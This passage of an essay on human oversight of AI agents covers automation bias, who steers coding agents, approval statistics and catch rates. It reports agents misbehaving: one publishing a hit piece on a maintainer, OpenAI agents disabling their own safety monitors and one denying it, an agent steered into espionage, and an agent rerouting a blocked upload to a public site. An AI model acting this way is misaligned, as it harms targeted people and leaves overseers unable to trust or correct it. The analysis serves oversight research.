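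Results from working clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. An analysis could distinguish the two sets little better than chance, and the tests and treatments recorded in them didn't differ significantly. The paper calls this compelling evidence that the physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content. That seems too strong to me, because if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed, the notes would look the same whether or not the physicians checked anything. Nobody planted errors in the chatbot's advice, so the trial can show that the physicians' decisions didn't shift noticeably, but not what they would have done with bad advice.

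### Programmers who review AI-written code

There is less evidence about people in the developer's position. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI-written code, lists automation bias and fatigue among the effects that researchers still need to study in controlled experiments and field studies.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether programmers notice mistakes. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people can check a few AI-written assertions instead of reading all the code. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions written by older OpenAI models. They recognised 74 per cent of the correct ones but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and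 were about equally confident in both judgements.

Participants accepted 74 per cent of the correct assertions and 51 per cent of the incorrect ones, so their judgement was somewhat informative but would have missed about half of the mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are close together, and the assertion compares only numbers with different values. If the list contains the same number twice, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion ignores that pair and raises an error. Ten programmers who thought aloud while judging assertions often compared each clause with the written description. A clause like this one matches the description well, so the mistake is easy to miss.

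The experiment doesn't show that the programmers deferred to an AI, because they didn't judge any human-written assertions for comparison. They may simply have found the task hard. The cause matters less to the shop than the result, because a reviewer who can't recognise a bad command offers little protection even if they judge it independently.

Other experiments change only what reviewers believe about the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The reviewers spent up to 60 per cent longer looking at the labelled passages when the code was more complex. But the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure how closely people read, didn't change. The researchers had inserted faults in the code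 but didn't measure whether anyone found them, so it isn't clear that the extra time helped.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers, nearly all of whom used AI themselves, to review the same four pieces of code under different labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, but they rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the label described the author as junior. The researchers made comments optional at first, but started requiring at least one because some engineers left none, even on code with planted bugs.

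Sometimes the AI reviews the work and a person checks the review. In an experiment with 29 developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that reviewers who were given ChatGPT's review kept 89 per cent of the issues it raised, but did not find a greater number of serious problems than reviewers who worked by hand. They may have been right to keep those issues, but the result casts doubt on the hope that an AI's first pass frees people to look for the most serious faults.

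### What people have tried

Training is one remedy, and its effect depends on what it teaches. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, on a shorter version of the flight task. Some learned that they *could* verify the aid's instructions, some that they *must*, and some that people tend to rely on such aids too much and make two particular kinds of error. Students in the last group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43 per cent), about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those who had only learned that they could verify them. No version of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because it is harder to remember to look for an event that nobody has mentioned than to check an instruction that has appeared.

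The same experiment tested two other common safeguards. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and neither did adding a second student to the crew to share the monitoring. People may put in less effort when someone else is also responsible, and the second student had multiplication problems to do, just as a colleague would have other work. So a shop that asks two developers to approve each deletion can't assume it has doubled its protection.

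Results on accountability are mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or they may have felt that way because they were already careful people. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did reduce errors among students by making them accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Accountability can therefore help in some conditions, but an employer can't make people feel accountable just by telling them they are.

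A more direct method is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think, using 199 participants. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Deciding first also takes time. The developer could write down how many orders she expects before she reads the agent's count, but she can't plan all 300 steps in advance without losing the benefit of having an agent. The method suits a few irreversible steps much better than a long stream of commands.

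Showing how uncertain the AI is could direct people's attention to the doubtful cases. This works only if the AI's stated confidence falls when it is more likely to be wrong, but research cited by Margondai and colleagues found that models reported high confidence even then. If the agent is wrongly certain that every order has arrived, showing its confidence will steer the developer away from the problem.

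Explanations have a similar weakness. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, comments explaining the assertions gave no overall benefit. Programmers were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones, and more confident with poor comments than with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same risk in medicine, where explaining a wrong recommendation can increase trust in it. It also reports that people defer more as independent checking becomes harder. This suggests giving the developer an easy way to count the orders herself instead of a longer explanation of the agent's claim that they have all arrived.

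Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction through a "reflection machine" that questions people about their decision and a "defeater" that presents a reason to doubt the system's recommendation. Before the old database is deleted, for example, the scaffold could show the user that a monthly report had read from it three weeks earlier. This kind of friction is promising because it provides new evidence, whereas a bare "Are you sure?" prompt is close to the "Verify" label that didn't work. Friction can also become less effective over time, since people who see the same warning every day learn to click through it.

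### A personal failing or a property of the design

If the developer is an outside checker, her job is to find out whether the agent is right, and she fails at it if she approves a deletion without looking at the count on her screen. Jovchevski and colleagues defend a version of this reading. They argue that weak automation bias plausibly involves negligence, which in high-stakes work can be a moral failure. They see strong automation bias as a kind of deference that interferes with a person's autonomy and their duty to use their own judgement. They count only errors that people had the evidence and a reasonable opportunity to avoid.

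Some evidence supports this reading. Students facing the same screen followed anywhere from none to all six of the wrong instructions, learning about the bias reduced their errors, and pilots who felt responsible checked more. These findings would be hard to explain if people had no control over the bias. We also excuse people less readily when they could have checked at a glance.

Someone who treats the human and the machine as one system will ask why the arrangement produces so many of these errors. Students, pilots and radiologists all make them, and greater experience doesn't eliminate them. In the 1999 experiment, missed events rose from 3 to 41 per cent when students were given an aid, and it is hard to believe that those students happened to be the negligent ones. An engineer who knows that reviewers will follow many of a system's wrong recommendations can plan for that, as they would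 for a valve that sometimes sticks. On this view, a designer who puts a fluent recommendation next to a "yes" button, and gives the reviewer ten other things to do, is responsible for a good part of the result.

The two readings are compatible, though they lead to different remedies. Traffic engineers can predict roughly how many crashes a badly designed junction will cause each year, but a driver who crashes there while texting is still at fault. The prediction also doesn't make drivers part of the junction. Automation bias can likewise be a predictable result of the approval screen without making the developer and the agent a single agent. It shows only that her errors depend on the agent's, so nobody should treat the two as independent safeguards.

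Researchers would have to observe the same people using several designs to find out which reading fits better. If a few people miss bad commands on every screen while their colleagues catch them, the problem lies mainly with those people, and the shop should train or replace them. If nearly everyone misses bad commands on one screen and catches them on another, the shop should change the screen. A record of what each person looked at would also help, because someone who never opened the order count needs a different remedy from someone who read it and believed the agent instead. The existing experiments mostly compare different people under different conditions, or the same people under one design, so they can't show how much of a particular developer's error would remain on a better screen.

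## Who steers when people work with AI agents

A better approval screen might help the developer catch more of the coding agent's bad commands, but catching mistakes is only one way she affects the database move. She also asked for it in the first place, and she can call it off. Kees and janus wanted the human to be the only one steering, which makes steering sound like a single job. It is really several jobs, and different people or programs can do them. To find out who is steering, one can ask:

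- Who sets the goal?
- Who chooses the steps?
- Who notices trouble?
- Who can stop the process?

The developer set the goal when she asked for the move, but she left the agent to work out what counts as finished. The agent also chooses most of the steps. The developer, the agent, or a customer whose order has vanished may notice that something has gone wrong. The customer can only complain, while the developer can stop the job and the company that hosts the model can cut off access to it.

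Whoever sets the goal and chooses the steps decides where the work is heading. Other people can change its course only if they notice a problem and can stop the process. A train passenger who can reach the emergency brake doesn't choose the route, and the brake doesn't help if they are asleep when something goes wrong. The five user roles that Feng and colleagues describe combine setting goals, choosing steps, noticing problems and stopping the process in different ways.

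### A causal test of agency

We can more easily say who chose a step if we can tell whether a party's choices are aimed at a result. To test for this, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their actions if those actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. Orseau and colleagues' score uses only what a system actually does, so Kenton and colleagues think it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

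Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If someone changes *q* to 0.1, heading right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that knows this will head left.

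An experimenter can work backwards from such changes to find out what the mouse wants. They alter one feature of the setting at a time, such as how slippery the ice is, and record whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes. To find out why it changed, they then remove causal links, such as the effect of the mouse's position on whether it gets the cheese. Without that link, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The method labels the cheese as the goal because the mouse cares about it for its own sake.

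The developer passes this test. She would refuse to delete the old database if a colleague told her that it would break the accountant's report, so her approval depends on what she thinks the deletion will do. But the test assumes that people learn of the change. If she approves the deletion because the agent's summary doesn't mention the report, she is still an agent, even though she doesn't know the fact that would have changed her decision. Passing the test shows only that she could steer if she had the right information.

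The coding agent is harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned through reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training ends, because it is frozen and can't adapt, and they count the training process as an agent instead. A coding agent's weights are frozen too, but people can tell it when circumstances change, as they can tell a person. If the prompt states that deleting a table on this server also deletes its backup, and the agent then archives the table instead, it has adapted without further training. That seems enough for the model and its scaffold to count as an agent on matters they can get information about. Many of the coding agent's other habits come from training, so the company that trained it also helped choose its steps.

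In another of the paper's examples, a human can override the agent's decisions, and the agent's best policy depends on how the human does so. The coding agent may likewise stop proposing deletions after the developer refuses one, either because it is trying to do what she wants or because it is trying to get its commands past her. One could test which by telling the agent that its next command will run without her seeing it. If it avoids deletions only when she is watching, it is treating her refusals as an obstacle.

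The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of the database job includes whether the tables reach the new server but omits whether the orders survive, the method would label the copied tables as a goal, although the developer wants them copied only to preserve the orders. If the model omits her approvals, the method would label the commands that run as decisions, and a reader could easily attribute her choices to the software. Kenton and colleagues accept that choosing variables means choosing a frame, as Abel and colleagues later argued about agency in general.

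The method also cannot determine whether the developer and the coding agent are one agent or two. Kenton and colleagues applied it to a robot that helps a human and shares the human's goal, and it assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They regard this as a mistake because they had set up the example with two agents. They also model an actor and a critic as two agents in a detailed description and as one in a coarser description, and consider both descriptions accurate.

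*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a more basic criticism. The same causal model can be written with or without separate variables for the rules that produce each outcome, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper also describes the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical. The test is still useful for asking what each party would have done differently if their choices had had other effects.

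### What users of coding agents do

Usage records give a rougher idea of who steers by showing how often people step in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could turn these prompts off and could interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's use of these controls varied in late 2025 and early 2026.

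| Measure | Lower experience or earlier date | Higher experience or later date |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% for users with about 10 sessions | About 9% for more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes in October 2025 | Over 45 minutes in January 2026 |
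| Human interventions per session at Anthropic | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. "The longest turns" here means the longest 0.1%. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed.

The figures on approval and interruption compare users with different amounts of experience, but the figures on turn length compare different dates. Longer turns could therefore reflect better software or more ambitious tasks, not only more experienced users. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as evidence that better models weren't the only cause. They got somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new people were joining.

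Later figures show that users treat plans and commands very differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. By June 2026, about 48 per cent of command-line users had written a rule that in practice let almost any command run without approval.

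There is less evidence from other sources. Anthropic cites two studies from 2025. Pan and colleagues found in a survey that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by people. Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents, which fits the rise in automatic approval. But the detailed figures on prompts and interruptions come from one company's product, which people mostly use for programming. Anthropic also published the figures on permission prompts to explain why it was replacing them, so it had a reason to emphasise how little attention people gave them.

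### Fewer approvals and steering by exception

Users who approve fewer commands may be steering less, or they may still be steering by letting the agent work and stepping in only when something goes wrong. Anthropic favours the second explanation because experienced users both auto-approve more and interrupt more often. The high rejection rate for plans also supports it. Rejecting one plan can redirect dozens of commands, so someone who argues about the plan and then lets the commands run may steer more than someone who reads every command but never questions the plan.

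The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. According to The Decoder, the same data show that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions also don't redirect the work. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 5 per cent changed the requirements. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user had already got enough help. If new and experienced users both interrupt for this mix of reasons, an interruption redirects the work in about 2 per cent of new users' turns and about 3 per cent of experienced users' turns (37 per cent of 9 per cent).

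Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions were probably already different from those who gave up after ten, so the comparison doesn't show how any one person changes. The timing of interruptions would be better evidence. If users tend to interrupt soon after the agent makes a mistake, they are monitoring it, but they probably aren't if their interruptions are unrelated to its mistakes.

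Users who steer by exception may also step in too late, because they interrupt an agent that is already working instead of approving each command before it runs. This hardly matters for a file edit that they can undo, but some actions can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface appear irreversible. At that rate, a job of 300 steps would contain two or three such actions, and deleting the old database could easily be one of them. The developer could reasonably stop approving ordinary commands but insist on approving irreversible ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

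The agent also influences which exceptions the user hears about. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of stops. Such questions give the user a real say in the steps, but only when the agent recognises that there is something to decide. The coding agent might ask the developer which tables to copy first but never ask about the accountant's report, because it doesn't know that anyone reads the report.

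Since August 2026, a second AI system has done much of the work of spotting risky actions in Claude Code. In auto mode, now the default for most individual and small-team subscriptions, a classifier checks each action and blocks any it flags as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

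The user still sets the goal and can stop the agent, but Anthropic now decides much of what counts as trouble. The approval figures from before the change therefore describe an arrangement many users no longer have. They also can't show whether approvals made the work safer, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The goal was clearly his, because Alpöge (2026) describes planning to work on the problem since his student days.

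Alpöge and Claude both chose steps, with Claude choosing more as the work went on. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a much simpler setting, so he guided the work towards a setting where they might do so again. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." At one point the argument needed many repetitions of a construction called a theta lift. Claude suggested that a sum of length *X* needed a chain of √*X* lifts, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Some of this mathematics was outside his expertise, and he released the proof before he had mastered it.

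He could do this responsibly because a computer program did most of the error checking. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four checks of all this code, including one with a separately written checking program, and none found an error. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run the checks, but the checking programs determine the result, and anyone can repeat the checks. People still had to confirm that the theorems stated in Lean are the ones mathematicians care about, which is far easier than following the proof.

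The developer has no equivalent of Lean. A program can count the orders on both servers, but it can't prove that nobody in the shop still needs the old tables. Letting the agent outpace her is therefore riskier than it was for Alpöge.

Alpöge could have stopped the work at any point. He also chose when to announce the proof, after asking Anthropic's leadership what he was free to do.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that a brilliant mathematician drove the process. An earlier attempt, in which the goal alone was not enough, gives this some support. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had not managed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, but had produced a different result about the zeta function, the central object in the problem,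 as an unintended by-product.

But Alpöge's guidance wasn't the only difference between the two attempts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the timeline of the successful attempt begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Testing Marcus's claim fairly would mean giving the same model the same starting ideas without Alpöge. Even if the model then succeeded, Alpöge would still have steered the original successful attempt.

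People disagree about how to credit such work, even in the titles of these pieces. Marcus describes Alpöge as solving the problem with Claude's help, Mowshowitz names Claude first, and Rubinstein joins the two names with a slash. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that an AI system can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible for its contributions. The scientists who use it must oversee it carefully, disclose what it did and answer questions about the work. On this view, how many of the steps Claude chose doesn't affect authorship.

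In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether humans, AI or both together make the discoveries. This is compatible with Pennock's position, because a person can answer for a proof without having thought of every idea in it. Pennock's demand for careful oversight is harder to meet, since Alpöge could not personally judge every part of the argument. He relied on Lean to check that it was correct and says he intends to do his best to understand it and explain it to others.

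### An espionage campaign with human supervisors

People can also keep firm control of the goal while an AI does most of the work towards it, with much worse results. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the campaign as autonomous AI operations with human supervision.

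Captain Compliance's *The First Anthropic AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* reports that the campaign's operators chose the targets, which included technology companies and government agencies, and gave authorisation at critical points. Between those points, the AI mostly chose its own steps. eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* adds that the AI documented its findings for people to review at key decisions and prepared summaries so that the operators could approve the removal of data.

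The AI ran most of the commands in the campaign, but the operators chose which organisations to attack. They were doing what the developer does when she sets a task and approves only the most important steps. The number of steps a person leaves to an AI is therefore a poor guide to how much of the result is due to that person.

The operators' approvals did not protect the organisations under attack, because the operators wanted the attack to succeed. Anthropic, which hosted the model, disrupted the campaign. A company that hosts a model can sometimes stop a process that its users want to continue, but only if it notices the process.

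Captain Compliance also reports that the operators manipulated Claude Code into playing this role. Kenton and colleagues' test helps explain how this steering works. An agent adapts to the effects it knows about, so someone who controls what it knows can direct it without changing how it chooses.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a minor performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the request. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post criticising Shambaugh by name. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and used them to portray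 him as a hypocrite.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched it between AI models from different companies. The operator says they did not commission the post or read it before it appeared. The Decoder reports that they have apologised to Shambaugh.

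If this account is true, the operator set a broad and fairly harmless goal, and the agent chose to pursue it by attacking someone who had turned it down. There is reason for caution, because the account also excuses the operator. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent and notes that people had posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. If the operator asked for the post, they chose both the goal and the most important step.

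Either way, the person who noticed the trouble couldn't stop it. Shambaugh could close the agent's request, but he couldn't shut the agent down, and for a while he didn't know who could. The agent was still active on GitHub, which hosts the library's code, when no one had yet claimed responsibility for it. The operator could have stopped it but, by their own account, hadn't read what it was publishing. Steering by exception fails in such a case even if everyone involved wants to prevent harm. A public contact address for the operator would have helped Shambaugh more than another approval prompt.

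The operator's apology suggests that they would have acted differently if they had read the post first. If so, they pass Kenton and colleagues' test, but only in the sense that better information would have changed their choices. They had set up the experiment to see what the agent would do without human intervention, so they had also chosen not to get that information in time.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

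Even users who want to monitor their agents may lose the means to do so. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one of them, which had been told not to send messages on a workplace chat app, switched off security alerts. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent later denied weakening the monitoring.

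OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The agents may have followed their instructions too eagerly, taking them as wider permission than anyone intended, or they may have had some tendency to avoid monitoring. More careful instructions should help if the agents misread them, but agents that tend to avoid monitoring may find another way to do it.

The immediate effect is the same for someone who steers by exception. Suppose the developer goes to bed during the database move and tells the agent not to message her before morning, meaning that it shouldn't ask her about small choices. If it also silences the alarm that would report missing orders, she can still stop the job but doesn't know of any reason to. She set the goal, but the agent now both chooses the steps and watches for trouble. If it wrongly reports in the morning that every alarm stayed on, she may not find out until a customer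 complains. Clearer instructions would help, but running the alarm on a system that the agent has no permission to change would be safer.

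## What a claim of human oversight can rest on

An alarm that the coding agent can't change is useful because it can still go off when the agent fails. Vendors often suggest that a human supervisor gives the same kind of protection. An oversight claim is a claim that a system is safer or more accountable because a human supervises or approves what it does. For example, a vendor who says the database move is safe because the developer approves every deletion treats her as a second, independent safeguard. If she gets her information and much of her judgement from the agent, they are likely to fail together, and her approval gives less protection than it appears to.

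*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on where agents' errors arise, cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74 per cent of 86 agent systems in use relied mainly on human evaluation.

### How two safeguards fail together

Suppose the agent checks its own work before the developer sees it, and this self-check misses 10 per cent of errors. The developer misses 20 per cent. If her misses are unrelated to the agent's, the share of errors that gets past both is

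0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

Now suppose she relies on the agent's report, and misses 80 per cent of the errors that the self-check missed. The share is then

0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, or 8 per cent.

Four times as many errors get through, yet her overall score could be the same. If she missed only about 13 per cent of the errors that the agent catches, she would still miss 20 per cent of all errors. A vendor who tested her and the agent separately would measure miss rates of 20 and 10 per cent in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the vendor would have to test her on errors that the agent had missed.

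A reviewer who depends on the agent can still be useful. Even in the second case, the developer stops a fifth of the errors that the agent missed. She may also depend on the agent for only some facts. She might know how many orders have arrived only from the agent's reports, but know from working at the shop that the accountant still uses the old tables.

She also keeps the power to stop the job. If a customer phones about a missing order, she can halt the move at once, even if she fully trusted the agent a minute earlier. That power helps only when she can learn of a problem from a source other than the agent before the damage is permanent. Passi and Singh (2026) make a similar point about pause buttons in *The Oversight Fallacy*. They studied scientists who test AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, and argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system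 can do, can see what it is doing and can control it.

Independence matters less if the claim is about accountability. A manager can reasonably want a named person to authorise the deletion and explain it to customers, even if that person is no better than the agent at spotting a bad command. In that case, though, the person's approval is not evidence that the deletion is safe.

### Two decision makers in series

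Engineers began to model this arrangement in the 1980s. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an automated monitor that alerts a person, who looks at the data and confirms or rejects the alert. They treated the two as watching "partially correlated noisy channels", meaning that both get imperfect information, with some of the same flaws.

Their analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their response threshold. Sensitivity is how well they can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The threshold is how much evidence they need before they refuse. Two equally sensitive reviewers can catch very different numbers of harmful actions if one of them refuses at the slightest doubt. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the usual measure of sensitivity as

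d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refuses, F is the share of harmless actions that they refuse, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0, and someone with a d′ of 5 is almost perfect. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good ones has a d′ of about 2.5.

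In a model that Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985, the person has two thresholds, a low one for when the machine raises an alarm and a high one for when it doesn't. This is sensible, because silence from a good machine is evidence that nothing is wrong. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given what the machine reported. If a wrong refusal and a wrong approval are equally bad, the person should refuse only when what they see is at least

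(1 − p) / p

times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad, they should divide this figure by ten.

Making an agent safer can lead its overseer to catch a smaller share of the harmful actions that remain. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and the developer catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the rest. Given how well she can tell harmful actions from good ones, her threshold for refusing is the best one if she thinks letting a harmful action through is about 18 times as bad as refusing a good one. If the agent then gets a self-check that removes 18 of the 20 harmful actions before she sees them, harmful actions become ten times rarer, so she should require evidence ten times as strong before refusing an action. She would then catch only about 47 per cent of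 the remaining harmful actions, even though her ability to recognise them, her knowledge and her priorities are unchanged.

The two together still do better than she did alone. About one harmful action gets through instead of four, and her wrong refusals fall from 49 to about five. But over 5 per cent of harmful actions still get through, not the 2 per cent predicted by multiplying the agent's 10 per cent miss rate by her old rate of 20 per cent. That prediction is too low because her misses now depend on the agent's, even though she reasons perfectly and never copies it.

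Real people reason less well than this. According to Bartlett and McCarley, experiments have found that people's thresholds move in the direction the model predicts, but not far enough. In their own experiments, people judged whether random images contained more blue or more orange, with help from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how a person and an aid might combine judgements. People performed about as well as the two least efficient models predicted. Nothing was at stake in this task, but it allowed the researchers to calculate the best possible result. The results show that people can have useful information of their own and still waste much of it.

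Sorkin and Woods also showed that the alarm setting that gives the best results for the machine alone, which designers usually choose, isn't the best setting for the machine and the person together. An agent that flags every renamed column might do well in a test by itself but overwhelm the developer with alarms. Woods adds that a machine's report quickly loses its value as evidence if the machine is biased towards one answer, even if it is good at detecting problems. The developer learns little from "all orders copied" if the agent is inclined to report success.

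### Redundant and diverse checks

Two developers who read the same summary are a redundant check, in Woods's sense, because both do the same job with the same information. This can help with lapses of attention, since the two may lapse at different moments, but it helps much less if the summary leaves something out. A count of the orders on both servers would be a diverse check, because it could reveal an error that is missing from the summary.

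A different reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, so the others found 22 errors that the best one missed. The seven errors that every system missed all involved information deleted from a paper, and more reviewers with the same weakness might never have found them. The study didn't measure false alarms, which would also increase as more systems were added.

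People may be better than AI at noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares reviews of the instruction files that people write for coding agents. In 109 of 139 cases where a human and an AI had reviewed the same AI-written file, the human raised a concern that the AI had missed. Nearly a quarter of the humans' comments were about completeness, against about 5 per cent of the AI's, which dealt more with matters such as formatting. A concern isn't always a real error, and these people were writing reviews, which takes more thought than answering a yes-or-no prompt. Still, this is good evidence that a human can catch problems that an AI reviewer misses.

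Oversight also depends on which cases the person sees. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When reviewers looked only at cases the AI had flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target for errors if the AI flagged every detectable error, and 17 if it flagged 60 per cent. When ordinary reviews of unflagged cases continued as well, the numbers were 27 and 25. The results then depended less on the AI because people could still find errors it had missed. Similarly, a developer who sees only the commands that a classifier flags as risky can't catch the risky ones it misses.

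### High approval rates

Vendors can easily count approvals, but the count shows little about whether anyone is checking. With the same 1,000 actions and no self-check, a developer who examines every action stops 16 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly refuses 49 of the 980 good ones, so she approves 935. An equally skilled colleague examines a random tenth and approves the rest unread. Another colleague refuses 65 actions at random without reading any, and so also approves 935.

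| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful actions let through | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines every action | 93.5% | 4 | 49 |
| Examines a random tenth | 99.35% | 18.4 on average | 4.9 on average |
| Refuses 65 at random | 93.5% | 18.7 on average | 63.7 on average |

The first and last reviewers have the same approval rate, but one lets through nearly five times as many harmful actions as the other. A rate near 100 per cent is also weak evidence, because it could come from a reviewer who barely looks or from a careful one whose agent almost never proposes anything harmful. Either could explain the high approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code.

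A claim of human oversight should rest on the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong or harmful proposals that the reviewer stops. This is 80 per cent for the developer, 8 per cent for the colleague who checks a sample and 6.5 per cent for the one who refuses at random. A vendor should also report the share of good actions the reviewer refuses, because someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate.

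### Catch rates in recent studies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured catch rates directly, by giving people problems that the researchers had planted.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. People approved 55 per cent of the unsafe actions with an ordinary prompt, but only 24.2 per cent when the prompt showed what the action would do in combination with earlier steps. Their approvals of good actions also fell, from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent. A plain log containing the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5 per cent. The difference between the log and the more informative prompt could be chance, so most of the improvement seems to have come from giving people the facts.

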